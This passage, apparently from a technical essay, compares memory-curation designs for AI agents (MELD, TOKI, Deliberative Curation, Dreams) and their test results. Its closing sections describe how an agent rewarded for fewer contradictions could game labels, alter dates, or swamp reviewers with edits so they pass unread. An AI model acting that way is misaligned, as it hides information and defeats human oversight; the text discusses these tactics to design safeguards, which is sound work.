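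A worked example by Sultan and colleagues shows how retracting old facts can go wrong. The system has stored that a user lives in Menlo Park when the user mentions a new job in Mountain View. A language model infers that the user now lives in Mountain View, and the rules retract the old home, although the user never mentioned moving. The system also discards facts that the model extracts with low confidence, and deactivates short-term facts that no agent has used within 24 hours. Both rules could apply to a cautious note that people rarely need.

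### Merging by adding a link

Lovén, Sauvola and colleagues (2026), in *MELD*, present a protocol for agents that keep separate memories and send each other claims. The receiving memory handles each claim as follows:

1. If the claim is stale or no longer active, reject it.
2. If no stored claim is related to it, add it.
3. If it contradicts the closest related claim, keep both and link them as contradictory.
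4. If it means the same as that claim and applies in the same context, merge the two.
5. Otherwise, keep both and link them as related.

MELD merges duplicate claims without deleting any. It labels the duplicate "deprecated" and links it to the claim that stays active, so people can correct a wrong merge by adding another link. It also records each decision and the checks behind it.

At step 3, MELD would link the runbook and the note as contradictory and keep both active, without choosing between them. It uses context, such as place and period, only from step 4 onwards, so context can prevent a wrong merge but not a false contradiction link. MELD might therefore also link the global refund policy and country X's policy as contradictory, although the link would record where each applies.

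In an example by Lovén and colleagues, offices in the EU and the US hold the same sentence requiring them to keep customer data for seven years. MELD links the two rules as related but doesn't merge them, because they apply in different jurisdictions. If it merged them, a change in US law could lead somebody to edit the EU rule as well.

MELD compares each new claim with at most two stored claims when checking for contradictions. If the firm had three runbooks that gave 80 °C, MELD might link the engineer's note to only one of them, and a technician who opened another would see no warning.

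### Two dates for every fact

Wang (2026), in *TOKI*, proposes to store two periods with every fact: when it held in the world, and when the system believed it. Document B, the old refund policy, shows why both matter. Suppose the refund period rose from 14 to 30 days on 1 January 2024, but staff entered the change only on 15 January. A store with both periods could hold these rows:

| Refund period | Held from | Held until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
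|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1 Jan 2023 | No end date | 1 Jan 2023 | 15 Jan 2024 |
| 14 days | 1 Jan 2023 | 1 Jan 2024 | 15 Jan 2024 | Still recorded |
| 30 days | 1 Jan 2024 | No end date | 15 Jan 2024 | Still recorded |

If a manager asks today which refund period applied on 10 January 2024, the answer is 30 days. The manager can also ask what the knowledge base showed on that date, which was 14 days. The firm can then see that it owes a refund to a customer whom staff turned away on day 20, and that the staff followed the policy they had.

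TOKI treats two facts as contradictory only if the periods in which they held overlap. The periods in the last two rows don't overlap, so correct dates clear the A–B flag without deleting anything. If nobody enters an end date for B, TOKI treats the two policies as contradictory.

The two restart temperatures overlap. Wang formalises four ways to choose between conflicting claims: take the latest, take the one with higher confidence, wait for outside confirmation, or apply a fixed policy. Waiting suits the pump case because it gives the firm time to hold an inquiry. Under all four, the rejected claim goes into an audit row, which ordinary searches leave out. If the runbook's temperature were chosen, the note would survive, but a technician who searched for the temperature would get the same answer as if an agent had deleted the note.

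A language model may also choose a different winner when it judges the same conflict again. TOKI stores the first verdict for each combination of facts, prompt, model and settings, and reuses it. An agent therefore can't get a different verdict by repeating the question, though it might by changing the prompt.

### Putting edits to a group

Johnson (2026), in *Deliberative Curation*, proposes that a group of agents decide on each new text or edit, and that only a separate program carry out the decision. An edit takes effect if nobody objects within a set time, for example three hours for routine topics and six for sensitive ones. If somebody objects, reviewers can discuss the edit and then vote without seeing each other's votes. An unclear result goes to an arbiter, and a person can review the case if the dispute continues.

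Suppose a curation agent proposes to remove the 60 °C figure from the engineer's note. If the engineer is on leave and nobody else objects, the edit takes effect after a few hours. If somebody objects, the outcome depends on reviewers who may know nothing about the pump. Johnson also warns that agents running on the same model make correlated errors, so five votes may be little more informative than one.

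The voting rules can also work against minority positions. A vote's weight depends on the reviewer's reputation, which falls when the reviewer votes against the final decision. A reviewer who rightly defended the note against a mistaken majority would have less influence next time. Johnson partly compensates for this by rewarding agents whose later challenges succeed and penalising those who approved the faulty text.

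### A tidied copy beside the original

Dreams, Anthropic's memory-tidying feature, is available as a research preview. It reads an agent's existing memory and 1 to 100 transcripts of past sessions, then writes a new memory store. It merges duplicates and replaces outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value. Users can ask it to keep specific content unchanged.

If the agent's memory contained both restart temperatures, Dreams would probably keep only the later one in the new store. It never modifies the original store, though, so both would remain there. Anthropic suggests that users review the new store and discard it if they don't like it. This protects them from a bad rewrite much better than editing the only copy would.

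The protection depends on somebody comparing the two stores. Anthropic's documentation describes no required approval step, and its sample code attaches the new store directly to the agent's next session. If nobody checks, the agent works without the engineer's temperature, and the original store helps only if somebody later suspects a loss. An organisation can also hold only a limited number of memory stores, which gives it a reason to delete old ones.

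Repeated runs make losses harder to find. Suppose a store has 2,000 correct entries and each run wrongly drops 1% of the remaining entries. After ten runs, about 190 are missing, but comparing the last two versions would reveal only about 18 of them. The firm should therefore keep the first version and compare later ones with it.

### What the tests measured

The researchers behind each system ran these tests themselves. Sultan and colleagues report no quantitative evaluation.

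| System | Test | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| LatticeMind | 75 questions with conflicting sources | One model reading all the sources: 63% correct | 97% |
| LatticeMind | Questions about software projects, with outdated notes mixed in | Running summary: 0.70 | 0.83 |
| MELD | 78 pairs of claims that it should not merge | No contradiction check: 7 wrong merges | 1 |
| MELD | Finding the evidence for 200 questions | One central store: 0.619 | 0.630 |
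| TOKI | 1,444 questions about long conversations | TOKI without its structured memory | Accuracy higher by 0.49 |
| Deliberative Curation | Simulated review of 1,000 items | Simple majority vote: 79.1% of accepted items were good | 82.6% |

LatticeMind's largest gain came in a test of choosing the right answer. A system that deleted every losing claim could have scored just as well, so the test doesn't show whether keeping those claims helps. The result also comes from a single run with one model. When Zhou and colleagues used histories from a real software project, a one-pass summary scored 0.61 and LatticeMind scored 0.51.

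Lovén and colleagues constructed the 78 pairs used in MELD's merging test. With so few pairs, the true rate of wrong merges on similar material could be as high as about 7%. The comparison with a central store tested whether separate memories could match it. MELD did slightly better, but the difference could be due to chance.

Wang also checked eight systems for design faults, such as losing overwritten facts or allowing a second judgement to produce a different winner. Every existing memory system that used a language model to judge new claims had at least one of these faults. Wang considers the direct comparison with other memory systems too small to show that TOKI performs better.

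Johnson's simulation used 100 scripted agents and no language models. Forty were honest and voted according to each item's true quality, which nobody can see in the pump dispute. When Johnson made only 25 honest, the share of accepted items that were good fell to 80.7%, compared with 74.0% for a majority vote. Hiding the votes helped most, and without it the share fell by more than 8 percentage points. Discussion before the vote made no significant difference. The simulation left out the rule that silence means acceptance.

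None of these tests involved an agent rewarded for consistency. The case for using such systems against metric gaming therefore depends on their design, and in particular on whether the agent has any other way to change or delete the stored text.

### The costs of keeping everything

Text takes up little space. If a firm has 10,000 documents of 10 kilobytes each and saves a full copy after every edit, ten edits per document per year add about one gigabyte.

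Clutter in search results is a bigger problem. In the MELD evidence test, five-result searches found less of the evidence when every duplicate stayed active (0.595) than when MELD had merged them (0.630). The difference disappeared when searches returned 20 results. Outdated notes did more damage in one of LatticeMind's tests. On questions where an agent had to ignore old claims, a plain collection of all the notes scored 0.25, while LatticeMind scored 0.83. A strict length limit probably made the plain collection look worse than it would in ordinary use.

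A firm can avoid most of this clutter by hiding duplicates and superseded documents from ordinary searches while keeping them available on request. It should show each open dispute beside the claim it concerns. The labelled version of the pump firm's knowledge base worked this way. It answered six of the seven questions correctly and reported the dispute.

Reviewing flagged conflicts takes a lot of time. Lovén and colleagues tested MELD's contradiction check on 48 more natural pairs of claims, eight of which they had altered to conflict. It caught all eight but also wrongly flagged 13 others. If a firm had 1,000 flags with the same share of false alarms and spent ten minutes on each, the review would take 167 hours, including 103 on false alarms. The firm could leave most flags as labels and investigate only those where a wrong instruction would be expensive or dangerous.

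An organisation may be legally required to erase a person's data or to destroy records after a fixed period, which a system that only adds labels can't do. Johnson proposes a flag that immediately hides leaked personal data while reviewers examine the complaint. This limits the harm but doesn't delete the data. With Dreams, the same personal detail could be in the original store, the new store and the session transcripts, so the organisation would have to delete it from each.

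Erasure needs particular care when rules conflict. In another example by Lovén and colleagues, one rule requires a firm to keep customer data for seven years and another requires it to delete the data after two. Until somebody with authority settles the conflict, the firm can't tell whether it must keep or destroy a three-year-old record, and destroying it can't be undone.

The person responsible for records should authorise each erasure, and a program separate from the curation agent should carry it out. The program can leave an entry with the date and the legal reason but none of the erased content. The firm should also recalculate the agent's starting score after an erasure, so that the agent gains nothing by proposing erasures.

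### How an agent can game labels

Labels can improve a score as easily as deletions can. If the pump firm's detector skips superseded documents, an agent can mark A, E and G as superseded and reduce the contradiction count from four to zero. Most readers would then miss the same information as if the agent had deleted all three. The text would still exist, so the firm could undo the damage, but somebody would have to notice it first.

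An agent can also change the details that a system uses to judge a conflict. In TOKI, it could change the dates on the engineer's note so that 60 °C appeared to have stopped applying before the runbook took effect. TOKI would then no longer treat the two as contradictory. In LatticeMind, it could relabel the note as a stale observation, which is worth only 4 points. MELD's members share a security key, and the protocol doesn't stop a dishonest member from claiming high authority and overruling a claim.

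The firm can remove much of the incentive by counting a flag as open until a person confirms the label that would clear it. An agent that marks a document as superseded should have to name the replacement, and the person who confirms this shouldn't be the replacement's author. Dates and evidence types need the same protection, because changing them can also clear a flag.

Confirmation works only if reviewers have time to read what they approve. Suppose an edit takes effect if no reviewer objects within three hours, and the reviewers can read 20 edits an hour. If an agent submits 600 edits at once, 540 take effect unread. An agent could also refer hundreds of trivial disputes to people, who might start approving its suggestions without checking them. Either could happen without the agent planning to overwhelm the reviewers, if training or selection favours agents whose edits take effect.

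Johnson limits how many disputes one agent can file and how many times agents can dispute the same text. No simulated agent reached the first limit, so its effect is unknown. The second limit could help protect an error. If several agents used up the runbook's allowance on weak objections, the system would freeze the runbook with the 80 °C figure unchanged and refer it to an administrator, and the engineer's better objection would have to wait.

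A firm could limit how many edits an agent can have awaiting review, based on how many the reviewers can read properly. If nobody reads an edit in time, the old text should stay. To check whether reviewers are paying attention, the firm could occasionally add harmful edits of its own to the queue and count how many they reject.
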